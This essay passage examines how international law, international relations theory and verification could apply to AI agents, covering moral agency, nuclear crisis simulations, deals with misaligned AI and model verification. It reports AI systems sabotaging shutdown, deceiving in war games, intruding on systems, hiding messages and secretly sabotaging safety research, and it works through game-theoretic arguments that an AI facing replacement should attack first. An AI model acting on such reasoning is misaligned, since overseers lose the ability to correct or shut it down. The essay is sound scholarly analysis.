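Treaties can last for decades, and international law has ways of deciding who still owes the obligations when a state changes in that time. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia took over its treaties and its seat on the Security Council. Soviet nuclear missiles also stood in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, so in 1992 those three states, Russia and the United States signed a protocol that made all five parties to START, the treaty on reducing strategic weapons. This let the United States know which state to ask about each missile.

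No such rules exist for AI systems. A's agent runs on a model that its developer will probably replace within a year, and the replacement may have no memory of the promise. A could undertake to pass the text on to each successor, but then A, rather than the agent, would be making the commitment and providing the continuity.

With the stray, B would have no such state to rely on. The stray might swap its model for a better one, merge its notes with those of another AI agent or split into groups that want different things. Armed groups also change, and mediators often find that a faction has rejected what its former leaders signed, so they negotiate limited agreements about specific conduct and go back when the group changes. If B ever had to deal with the stray, common Article 3 would be a better model than the UN. B could accept a promise to stay out of the grid, state in the text that the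 promise did not affect the stray's legal status, and keep its complaint against A for letting the stray loose.

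## Whether AI systems are actors in international relations theory

Common Article 3 lets a government make a limited agreement with rebels without settling what the rebels are. Scholars of international relations find that question harder to avoid, because explaining why wars start and treaties fail requires identifying who did what. They call participants that pursue aims and make choices "actors". Being an actor has no legal effect. Anglo-Iranian Oil, for example, was an actor in the 1951 crisis over Iran's oil but could not be a party to a treaty.

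According to Bode's *AI Technologies and International Relations*, research on AI in this field has mostly dealt with the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Researchers are only starting to ask which actors matter.

### Why states count as actors

Nearly every school of international relations theory counts states as actors. Realists, who explain politics mainly through power, usually treat a state as one rational decision-maker. Liberal scholars pay more attention to companies and international organisations, though many, like the realists, have regarded the organisations as instruments of their members. Constructivists, who stress norms and identities, have done more to defend the idea that states are actors. Alexander Wendt, one of the best known, wrote in 1999 that "states are people too".

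A state has no brain, and when one state attacks another, particular officials give the orders. Some scholars admit that treating a state as a single decision-maker is only a convenient assumption. It is useful because a state may keep the same policy through four governments, which nobody could explain by studying one set of officials. But if usefulness were enough, AI agents would already qualify as actors, because the easiest explanation for why OpenAI's agents edited a German wiki thousands of times is that they were trying to pass each other messages.

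People also blame states and demand reparations from them, and a convenient assumption is a poor basis for that.

### Moral agents and principals

In *Moral agents and legal persons*, Fleming (2017) distinguishes two common justifications for holding a state responsible instead of its officials. Under the agential theory, which dominates in philosophy and international relations, a state is responsible because it is a moral agent, meaning that it can bear duties and deserve blame. Under the functional theory, which prevails in international law, a state is a legal person that acts through individuals, as a client acts through a lawyer.

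Toni Erskine, a political theorist, is a leading defender of the agential view. In Erskine's account, an organisation is a moral agent if it has an identity beyond that of its members, a procedure for reaching and reviewing decisions, the means to carry them out, continuity over time and a conception of itself as a unit. Most states and large companies meet these conditions, but the G7 does not because it has no formal structure for deciding and acting as one body. Its members therefore bear the responsibility.

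The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group's decision can differ from its members' views. Suppose B's three ministers agree that B should expel A's ambassador if and only if A caused the blackout and the treaty covers it. One minister believes both. Another believes that A caused the blackout but that the treaty does not cover it. The third believes that the treaty covers it but that A did not cause it. A majority accepts each condition, but a majority also opposes expulsion. If the cabinet decides all three questions by majority vote, it contradicts itself. If it votes only on the conditions and acts on the result, it expels the ambassador although most ministers oppose this.

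The functional theory does not require anyone to show that a state can think, only that someone acted with authority in its name. Fleming argued in 2017 that the theory also helps to explain why international law does not hold states criminally responsible, and suggested calling states "moral principals". Fleming's later book, *Leviathan on a Leash*, takes the idea of representation from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. According to *Rilla on Leviathan on a Leash*, the book treats both existing theories as flawed. Hobbes thought that a state, like a bridge, can do nothing by itself. But as Fleming explains in *Introduction to Leviathan on a Leash*, even a bridge can have rights and duties if somebody has the authority to act for it.

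Under the agential theory, an AI system's abilities are decisive, so we would have to find out whether A's agent can understand a duty and change course because of it. Under the functional theory, it matters only whom the agent acts for. If A's cyber command sent it, A is responsible, however capable the agent is. The stray copy running on rented machines acts for nobody, so under the functional theory B has no principal to complain to. The two agents' abilities give no reason to treat them differently under the agential theory, because they are copies of the same model.

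Fleming's bridge example also suggests that a state could easily make an AI system a person by appointing an official to sign agreements in the system's name. The system would then have obligations without needing any abilities, but the official would be making the promises.

### Erskine's argument about machines

In 2024 Erskine applied the agential theory to AI. A moral agent has to understand what morality requires, reflect on its conduct and the likely results, and act on that reflection. The standard is modest, since ordinary adults meet it despite incomplete information and unreliable reasoning. It does not require consciousness, because companies and states count as moral agents without it. Erskine separates moral agents from moral patients, the beings to whom others owe duties because they can suffer. A baby is a patient but not an agent. A machine that became a moral agent would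 be like a company, which is an agent but not a patient.

Erskine argues that machines lack "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise the code that guides them, so that they could have chosen differently for reasons of their own. A moral agent must have this ability. The Phalanx, a naval defence system, can find, track and fire at a target by itself, but it is autonomous only in a weak sense. Until a machine has reflexive autonomy, its plans belong to its engineers and operators. Erskine distinguishes reflexive autonomy from freedom. A soldier forced at gunpoint to shoot a civilian can still judge the order, though we may excuse her for obeying it.

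Erskine worries mainly about what happens if people treat machines as moral agents too early. South Korea's Super aEgis II, an automated gun turret, can pick out a target, but an operator has to enter a password and give the command before it fires. An operator who accepts every target it selects may come to feel that the machine made the decision. Mary Cummings, who studies automation, calls this distance from one's own actions a "moral buffer". Erskine expects governments that consult AI systems about going to war to distance themselves from their decisions in the same way, sharing the blame with systems that cannot bear any.

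Erskine argues that acting together does not reduce anyone's responsibility, and that people with better tools should face higher expectations. Designers can help by reminding operators of their role. For example, one turret warns intruders that "we'll shoot", and the "we" includes the person at the controls.

Even a machine that really was a moral agent might not behave like a good soldier. Soldiers show restraint partly because they feel for the enemy, want others to respect them and hope for the same treatment in return. Erskine doubts that these motives would restrain a machine that feels no pain and has no place in human society.

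### Whether the argument holds in 2026

AI agents now come much closer to meeting parts of Erskine's standard. OpenAI's models recorded doubts about breaking into Hugging Face, which suggests they had some working grasp of a requirement. They went ahead anyway, but this does not disqualify them, since people often do wrong after a moment's doubt.

Taken literally, the demand that a machine be able to revise its own code is too strong, because no human can rewrite their own brain. It also fits language models badly, because their rules come from training and their plans are not simply those of their engineers. But this does not make the plans the model's own in Erskine's sense. A dog's habits, for example, are not its breeder's plans, but few people would call them the dog's considered choices.

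Erskine's treatment of organisations suggests a fairer comparison. An army reflects when it changes its rules after a massacre, and an AI agent that records a mistake and rewrites its instructions does something similar. The remaining difference is that a developer can retrain the model and undo whatever the agent learned, while outsiders can rarely undo what a state has learned. This is a good reason to keep today's company-run systems out of the category, but a weaker one for excluding a stray system that no developer can reach.

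The warning about misplaced responsibility has become more relevant. Anyone who saw the models in the Hugging Face intrusion as independent wrongdoers could easily overlook OpenAI's choice to test them with some safeguards off. The warning would hold even if machines became moral agents, because on Erskine's account the humans involved would still be fully responsible.

### Aims in crisis simulations

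Evidence can partly settle whether an AI system has aims of its own. If it does, those aims should stay much the same when someone asks about them again, rewords the question or gives the system a different role.

Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and the company Scale AI tested all three. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 scenarios. About half were crises in which a nuclear-armed state had to choose among five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. The researchers changed which state the model was advising, sometimes added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike, shuffled the options and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

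In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the questions. On 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Across the eight models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most eight percentage points.

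A model's advice depended heavily on which state it was advising, as one would expect of a representative. This need not be prejudice, since Jensen and colleagues note that some states do threaten early nuclear use. In a sample of answers they read closely, a quarter of those for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

The answers also depended on which model was asked. On the same crisis questions, the Chinese model ERNIE chose nuclear options 8% of the time, and GLM, also Chinese, chose them 23% of the time. This is evidence that the models have different dispositions, but not that they have aims, because a model can be more inclined to escalate without having a goal that escalation would serve.

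In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, over 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made a chosen action more violent.

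No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, mostly because it showed restraint, but won six of its eight games with one. Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of conflict but often went further than announced once the conflict turned nuclear. Payne interprets this as deliberate deception.

The games also produced a small test of Erskine's standard. In one turn, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and then threatened a strategic nuclear attack. The model could describe its own possible error without correcting for it. The game required every player to assess itself, so this is weak evidence of spontaneous reflection.

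Some of the models' apparent personality came from the script. Gemini described its unpredictability as a tool, but Payne's briefing had already called one of the two leaders unpredictable. GPT-5.2 also played that leader and never used unpredictability as a strategy, so the script does not explain everything. The models' refusal to concede is harder to interpret. Payne suggests that training may make concessions unlikely or that the models feared for their reputation. The requirement that each game end with a winner may also have encouraged it.

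Results depend heavily on the test used. In the multiple-choice questions, every model, including GPT-5.2, chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 64% of Payne's games. The gap is large, although the figures are not directly comparable because a game has many turns and some escalations were accidents. Likewise, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier tests in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States, whereas Jensen's models were least likely to choose nuclear options when playing that country.

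*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found a similar sensitivity in a simulated dispute over Greenland's sovereignty. Escalation in the simulation included military posturing, economic pressure, hostile rhetoric and leaving the alliance. All eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, escalated more often when the prompt primed them with coercion.

None of these experiments could have found an aim that belonged to the model alone, because each gave the model a state to advise or lead. Even a broken promise proves little in such a setting. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tracked the promises of models playing the board game Diplomacy and found that they broke promises of support or a joint attack most often, but betrayal is a normal way to win the game.

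Better evidence would come from how a system behaves when it has no assigned goal, or when its disposition conflicts with the goal it was given. The 2026 incidents don't quite provide this, because OpenAI's models were trying to get the answers to a test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI's o3 model came closer when it sabotaged its own shutdown, though it may only have been trying to finish its task.

### Influence without moral agency

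An entity can shape events without being a person, having aims or deserving blame. Actor-network theory, a school in the sociology of technology, uses the word "actant" for any participant, human or not, whose presence makes a difference to what happens. Slavina's *AI as a Political Artefact* (2025) applies the idea to the AI systems that armies and diplomats use to analyse information. The systems' designers choose the training data and decide which errors are acceptable, and so influence what officials see before they make a decision.

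The theory works well for finding influences, but it does not help B decide whom to complain to, because A's AI agent, the stolen password and the substation's faulty lock are all actants in the blackout. Slavina also points out that the theory has trouble explaining why people use the same system differently. A military command may use it for speed, while a diplomatic service insists on being able to challenge its results, because the people in each value different things.

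AI models' influence on how states act could become very large. *AI as Strategist* (Mazarr, 2026) offers four hypotheses about strategy in a future where AI models guide most of what governments do against each other. Mazarr had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play through strategy scenarios, react to one another's moves and discuss the lessons. These informal experiments suggest that models could trade dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage, and that even models aware of the danger of escalation could drift towards conflict.

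Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal and doubts that leaders would ever hand over strategy completely. But he worries that they might become afraid to step in when events move at machine speed. Models that leaders were afraid to interrupt would be actors in the sense that historians would have to study their moves to explain a war. The functional theory is clearer about responsibility than the agential one, since a government that authorised a model to act for it would be responsible for the model's moves even if its ministers had only watched.

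## Agreements made with AI systems themselves

Unlike a model that guides a government's strategy, the stray copy of A's agent, which rents its own servers, works for nobody. If B could not shut it down, B might have to consider bargaining with it. No state has yet done anything like this. Most thinking about such bargains concerns a nearer case, in which an AI system inside a company has aims that the company never intended.

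### Why both sides would attack

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, starts from current law. A company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will, with the support of the police and courts. If the system pursues goals of its own, every hour it spends on them costs the company money, so the company will want to replace it. Once replaced, the system cannot reach its goals, so it has a reason to strike first.

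The model is a game between two players, humans and an AI. Each can ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring it. If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring it. Humans therefore do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for the AI. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

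The numbers are invented, and the result depends on how they rank. If the payoff for a surprise attack were 2,900, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent. Salib and Goldstein admit that other games are possible, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. They also limit the model to "moderate-power" systems, because people can switch off a weaker system and a much stronger one could win with almost no losses.

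### Why a bare promise does not help

Threatening to punish the AI would not change its choice, because it already expects deletion. A mutual promise never to attack would not help either, because neither side could enforce it. No court would be left to hear the case if the AI broke the promise and won, and the AI would no longer exist to bring a claim if humans broke it.

A legal right not to be deleted does slightly more. The company would have to keep the AI running but could still make it work for the company's goals. Salib and Goldstein put the payoffs if the AI submits at 1,500 for the AI and 3,500 for humans. The AI would then prefer submitting to fighting, which would bring it 1,000, and humans would prefer exploiting the AI to leaving it alone.

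This peace is fragile. It disappears if the payoff for a one-sided attack falls from 5,000 to 3,999. Humans would then have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone. An AI left alone would attack. Honouring the right also requires humans to give something up every day, so the AI has good reason to expect that they will stop.

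### Many small exchanges

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. An AI could then, for example, agree to design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked.

Without a court, each such exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does, but a side that takes the goods without paying gets 5 and leaves the other with nothing. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, each side gets 2 when only one side cheats. Performing is then the better choice whatever the other side does.

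A successful attack gains 5,000 but ends the game, whereas trade gains each side 3 per exchange and can continue. After 1,667 exchanges each side has 5,001, more than it would have gained by attacking.

| | AI attacks | AI trades |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| Humans trade | 0 / 5,000 | over 5,000 / over 5,000 |

The arithmetic is right, but the model fixes an attacker's total at 5,000 however much it has already earned. In the model, an AI that had earned 4,000 from trade and then attacked would finish with 5,000 instead of 9,000. In practice it would probably keep much of what it had earned. Its past earnings would then give it no reason not to attack, and at every point it would compare 5,000 now with the value of all future trade.

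The value of trade may never reach 5,000, the value of attacking. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds. This is a mistake. If the relationship has a fixed chance of ending after each exchange, the expected value of all the trade is 3 divided by that chance. At one in a thousand, it is 3,000, and more rounds cannot raise it. Trade beats attack only if the chance is below 0.06% per exchange.

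With one exchange a day, this means that the AI should attack if it thinks the relationship has more than about a 20% chance of ending within a year. A model that expects its developer to replace it by next summer would be well over that threshold. With ten exchanges a day, the threshold rises to almost 90%. The argument therefore works much better for an AI that already trades often with people than for one receiving its first offer.

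Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack also remains a stable outcome, because neither side wants to trade while the other attacks. If trade is worth 5,001, the AI should attack once it sees more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance that humans will. If trade is worth 10,000, it can tolerate a chance of up to five in six. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant these rights early, while AI systems are too weak to demand them, because giving something up is better evidence of peaceful intentions than making a statement.

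Trade also has to stay worthwhile when AI does everything better than people. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she pays an accountant $300. An AI short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers for the same reason. If it were short of energy, which people also need to live, it would gain more by taking the power stations than by trading.

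*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) shows that even a peaceful bargain can be bad for people. Suppose an AI that does not care about humans could produce 90% of its full output without them. It would never give them more than 10% of the resources to keep them working, unless they could also hurt it. If people need more than that to live as well as they did before AI, trade cannot make them better off. The bargain guarantees them only what they would get if talks failed, which may be less than they had before AI.

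### Trade and peace between states

Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, had already compared AI systems with companies and states, which also have conflicting goals and use agreements to avoid the losses from fighting. The longer article gives the example of a war that would destroy a fifth of everything two sides own. If each side has an even chance of winning, war is worth 40% of the original total to each. Both would therefore do better under any settlement that gives each side between 40% and 60%.

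The article cites a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace.

The evidence suggests that trade tends to discourage war, but with large exceptions. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 although they were among each other's best customers. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War as a possible case of preventive war, in which a state attacks a rising rival before the rival grows too strong. They see the same danger with AI systems, which are getting stronger every year, but argue that the gains from trade would outweigh it. States usually have decades to judge a rival's growth, but people dealing with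 AI may have only months.

### Deals for an AI without rights

No AI system can sign a contract today, so other writers have looked for different ways to make agreements with them. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is about systems that secretly work against their developers but have less than a 1% chance of gaining lasting power. Such a system has few good alternatives to a deal, because its developer will soon replace it with a successor that may want something quite different.

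Under this plan, the company would deal with a foundation whose trustees must represent the AI's interests, within the law and without endangering people. The AI would reveal evidence of its own misalignment, report security holes and stop sabotaging safety research. In return, the company would give the foundation money to spend on the AI's behalf, perhaps on computing power or a donation to a cause. The trustees would keep most of the money in escrow, out of both sides' reach, until better tools could show whether the AI had kept the deal.

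The AI would then have to trust the trustees more than the company. Redwood Research concedes that it may be hard to bind trustees legally to serve an AI, so the arrangement depends heavily on choosing people who believe in the job.

*Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies even more on individuals. The company signs separate contracts with several people whom the AI trusts, such as the philosopher Toby Ord. Each person agrees to publicly recommend that AIs work for the company. The company agrees to pay each of them if the AI proves safe and useful for a fixed term and would spend the money acceptably. Each person also promises the AI that they will spend the payment as it asks.

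The legal parties are all people or companies, so if the company refused to pay, a court would see an ordinary contract dispute. But the promise to the AI has no legal force. The money would belong to the person who received it, and that person's creditors might claim it. One reader suggested using an escrow agent to remove the temptation to keep the money, and another asked what would stop the company from quietly settling with the people it owed. Nardo now thinks that most of the credibility would come from people known for keeping promises, and little from the legal arrangements.

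Either scheme fails if the AI thinks the offer is fake. *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems*, from the research organisation Forethought, observes that people routinely lie to AI systems in safety tests and that developers control most of what a system sees. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that companies promise never to deceive AI systems about deals, use a special string of text to mark messages as honest, and compensate systems they have deceived. A company would have to give up some useful tests to keep such a policy.

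Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes the only trial so far, a small experiment by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic. They let the model Claude 3 Opus object to tasks it did not want to do, and in some versions offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude accepted a deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated $4,000. But offering money changed its behaviour no more than offering a chance to take its objection to Fish, who is responsible for model welfare at Anthropic. The trial shows that an offer can affect what a model does, but not that the model wanted the payment.

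Payment can also backfire. Transformer points out that a system offered $5,000 for each piece of evidence of its past scheming might scheme more and save the evidence to collect the payments.

### Doubts about the AI and about the courts

It is unclear whom such a deal would bind. Salib and Goldstein treat the AI as a single player, arguing that identical copies that can coordinate behave like one decision-maker. But a model may pursue different aims in different settings. Nardo agreed in 2025 that existing systems were nothing like agents with lasting intentions. Redwood Research proposes training the model on documents about the deal so that its other instances know of it, but admits that this might not work.

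*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* argues that an AI whose aims shift can still make a simple deal, as long as the offer improves its behaviour. A company could buy evidence of sabotage from such a system, because the company can check the evidence at once, but it could not sensibly buy ten years of good conduct.

The AI may have equally good reasons to distrust human courts. Raphael Roche, replying to Nardo, compares it to a Palestinian before an Israeli court, or an Israeli before a Palestinian one. Nardo's scheme partly avoids the problem by having humans bring the claims. Salib and Goldstein answer that immigrants and foreign companies can often enforce contracts in places where they can't vote, and that governments rarely ruin them with taxes because the governments would lose the trade.

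But Salib and Goldstein also describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of merchants it suspected of being secretly Jewish, which made foreign merchants reluctant to do business with Portuguese ones. They use the case to show why a trading partner needs the right to sue. It also shows that a government can destroy profitable trade for reasons other than profit, which the payoff table does not allow for.

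### Doubts about power

A powerful AI could take the payment and attack later. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes an AI that needs zinc and can either buy it from humans or steal it. The AI will buy as long as it expects humans to punish theft, and they will do so only if punishing it would harm them less than accepting the loss. Even an AI that cares nothing for people would therefore obey the law until it became so powerful that humans no longer found punishment worthwhile.

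Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes changing what the AI prefers. Its example is an AI that prefers a certain $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Such an AI might accept modest wages over a small chance of ruling the world. But the plan still depends on training, and an AI becomes a candidate for these bargains only because its training has already gone wrong in some way.

Rights to make contracts and own property could also help an AI grow strong enough to break its agreements. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights cannot make things much worse. People could still control a weak system that had rights, an overwhelmingly strong one would win with or without rights, and one in between would attack immediately if it had none. So at worst, rights would delay the conflict, though Salib and Goldstein accept that the delay might make it harder for people to win. They would forbid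 AI systems from buying weapons or improving themselves without supervision, and would not give them a right to privacy or to copy themselves.

This reply depends on knowing which kind of system one has. Giving a system a bank account would be a mistake if its developer could still have shut it down safely, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that developers do not always know what their models can do. Arbel and colleagues point out that an AI without legal rights would collect resources less visibly, whereas a court can confiscate a registered company's assets. Their argument is a good one when applied to AI systems that keep most of their wealth where authorities can see it.

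The content of the rights matters too. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AI systems own their weights and the computing power they need, and that this right be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. Courts would lose their strongest penalties if they could never take these away. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances rights against each other and limits them after a fair procedure, so a system could have rights and still face shutdown. The second version is clearly safer for people, but an AI afraid of being switched off would find it less attractive.

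### An agreement with the stray

Suppose the stray now runs in six countries and B cannot remove it. B could first ask it for something B can check immediately, such as an account of how the original agent got into the substation. In return, B could provide a month of computing on servers B controls. If that worked, the stray could promise to stay out of the grid, a month at a time, in exchange for more computing. That promise would be much harder to check. The agreement could leave the stray's legal status open, as agreements with armed groups do.

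Escrow can also be used in agreements with AI systems. When Iran released the American embassy hostages in 1981, Iran and the United States did not trust each other, so Iranian funds were placed in an escrow account at the Bank of England. The bank released them once Algeria had certified that the hostages were out of Iran. A third state could hold a stray AI system's payment in the same way.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, a court makes cheating unprofitable, but no court has authority over both B and the stray AI system. B's own courts belong to one side, and only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. Salib and Goldstein answer sceptics about law by pointing out that AI companies and police forces do not operate in anarchy. That answer is weaker for governments, which mostly do.

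Repeated dealings can take the place of a court in small exchanges. Suppose honest trade gives each side 3 per round, while a side that cheats gets 5 once, after which neither trusts the other and each gets 1 per round. Honest trade is better if the chance of another round is above one half. But this only works if the victim can tell who cheated. If a copy of the stray AI enters the grid, the stray can say that it no longer controls the copy, and B cannot tell whether that is true.

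Punishing a larger default would be harder still. B might have to persuade all six countries to search their data centres, at a cost to their own businesses, over damage that only B had suffered. One of those countries might be earning money from the stray's rent. They would probably refuse, by the same reasoning as in the zinc case, and the stray could predict this.

The stray would have a similar problem with B's promise. Salib and Goldstein's game has a single player called "humans", but a treaty with B would not bind anyone else. If ten other states could each destroy the stray, and each had a one-in-ten chance of trying, the chance that at least one tried would be about 65%. A promise from B alone would therefore do little to protect the stray, and B would have to bring in the states that host the stray's servers before it had much to offer.

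## Verifying which model is running and what it did

One party to an agreement could break its promise without the other being able to tell, for example by running an undeclared AI agent alongside its declared ones. An agreement about AI agents therefore needs verification, a way for the parties to check that everyone is keeping it. States have the most experience with verification in nuclear weapons agreements.

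### How inspectors check missiles

New START, in force between the United States and Russia from 2011 to February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year, each side declared how many missiles and bombers it had and where it kept them. Every missile had its own identification number, and each side notified the other when it moved or destroyed one. Inspectors could make up to 18 short-notice visits a year to check the declarations. At a missile base they chose one missile, and the hosts opened its front end so the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover the warheads first, which hid their design but not their number.

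The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a harder job, because uranium comes in any quantity. Its safeguards aim to stop states diverting nuclear technology to military purposes (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). States declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal containers and install cameras. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths to collect stray particles. In 2003 these samples revealed undeclared highly enriched uranium at Natanz in Iran. Iran blamed imported equipment, so the agency had to investigate where the equipment came from.

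These methods work because a missile is large, comes from a known factory and can only be in one place. Inspectors who watch a state cut up a missile know that the state has one fewer. Nuclear material is easier to hide, but nobody can copy it, and working with it leaves traces that are very hard to clean up.

### What changes with a model

Meta's published model Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up about 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. B's inspectors could watch A delete the file and still not know whether other copies exist.

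A state can alter a model without any outward sign. A few hours of extra training might remove an agent's refusal to enter power grids, and the new model file would be the same size and answer most questions as before. Finding the chips that run the agent also proves much less than finding a missile launcher, because the same chips can do a bank's bookkeeping.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that a state has accurately declared how it uses its AI chips and rule out undeclared uses. For A and B, this means finding the computers, identifying the model that runs on them and checking what it did.

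### Finding the computers

Undeclared copies need chips and electricity. Ten thousand Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, draw roughly 13 megawatts with their servers, before cooling. Electricity records, satellite images and chip sales can reveal a site of that size. So can its staff, which is why Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six "layers" of verification. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, devices that tap data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use.

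States could set up the personnel layers with relatively little preparation. Baker and colleagues caution that whistleblowing's effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Inspectors can use sensors in a declared data centre to check whether the declared jobs account for all the computing done there. Suppose A has 10,000 chips at one site, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and declares jobs that add up to 6.5 million. Inspectors re-run parts of those jobs on a computer cluster that both sides trust, to check that the jobs need as much computing as A says. If the power readings show that all the chips were busy for the whole period, A has to explain the other 700,000 chip-hours, the work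 of about 970 chips running all month. But if the readings are accurate only to within 5%, 500 chips could run undeclared jobs full time without inspectors noticing.

Inspectors could also check the chips' memory. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a workshop report, mentions a proposal by Mauricio Baker to challenge a chip's memory or make the chip prove that it has erased its contents. In principle, inspectors could fill the spare memory with random data and demand it back at short notice. A chip storing that data would have no room for a hidden model.

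These methods work best against large operations. Baker and colleagues limit their study to thousands of chips running for several months, which is the scale of training a leading model or serving it to millions of people. A single agent needs far fewer chips. Engineers have run Llama 4 Maverick on eight H100s (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). Eight H100s fit in one server, which draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car uses. The 500 chips that escaped the power readings would be enough for 62 such servers.

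A could also rent the server in another country. B would then need that country's help, or a rule requiring data centres to identify their customers.

### Showing that the declared model is running

For the computers that A does declare, B wants to know that the model on them is the one A registered. The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights, so A could register the hash without revealing the model. When inspectors visit, they compute the hash of the file on the server and compare it with the registered one.

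A matching hash identifies the file, but another model may be producing the answers. A mismatch is not very informative either, because a harmless monthly update changes the hash just as removing the refusal would, so A and B would have to register every update. If a model were itself the party, as some scholars imagine, a promise tied to the hash would lapse at the first update.

Some newer chips can link the file to what is running. A feature called confidential computing lets a chip certify which software and model it has loaded, and keeps the data encrypted while the chip works. B then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever manages its keys. The feature also gives limited protection against someone who can physically open the machine, and in this case A owns it. According to the *AViD Workshop 2026* report, such hardware is unlikely to be enough by itself against a state that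 controls the data centre. Current versions are also unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

Inspectors can instead re-run a sample of the model's work. A supplies a prompt and its server's answer, and the inspectors run the same prompt through the registered weights to see whether the answers match. An honest operator can fail this test because AI chips add numbers in varying orders, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by comparing compact fingerprints of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. The fingerprints detect unauthorised changes to the model, but any test that tolerates rounding errors leaves a cheat a little room to hide something in them. Re-running also requires a machine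 that holds A's secret weights and that B trusts, and Baker and colleagues list such jointly secured clusters among the things that still need to be built.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer can use one to prove which model it is running without handing over the weights. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the developer commits to a model by publishing a kind of fingerprint of it, then attaches to each answer a proof that that model produced it. The company suggests that such proofs could help check compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

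In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best systems for producing these proofs were thousands of times slower than running the model. By November, Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, had cut the slowdown to about 72 times on average and 94 times at the heaviest load its makers tested. Pogorelec reports that one chip proves about 110 tokens (pieces of words) per second, and that the proof for 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check.

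This is still expensive for a whole data centre, where proving 1% of the answers would add about 72% to the computing bill and proving 0.1% would add about 7%. It is already practical for a cyber command with a handful of AI agents. If the speed held up over long records, one chip could prove a million tokens of an agent's output in two and a half hours, and B could check the proofs in under five hours. Proving the output of an agent that rereads its notes at every step would take more computation.

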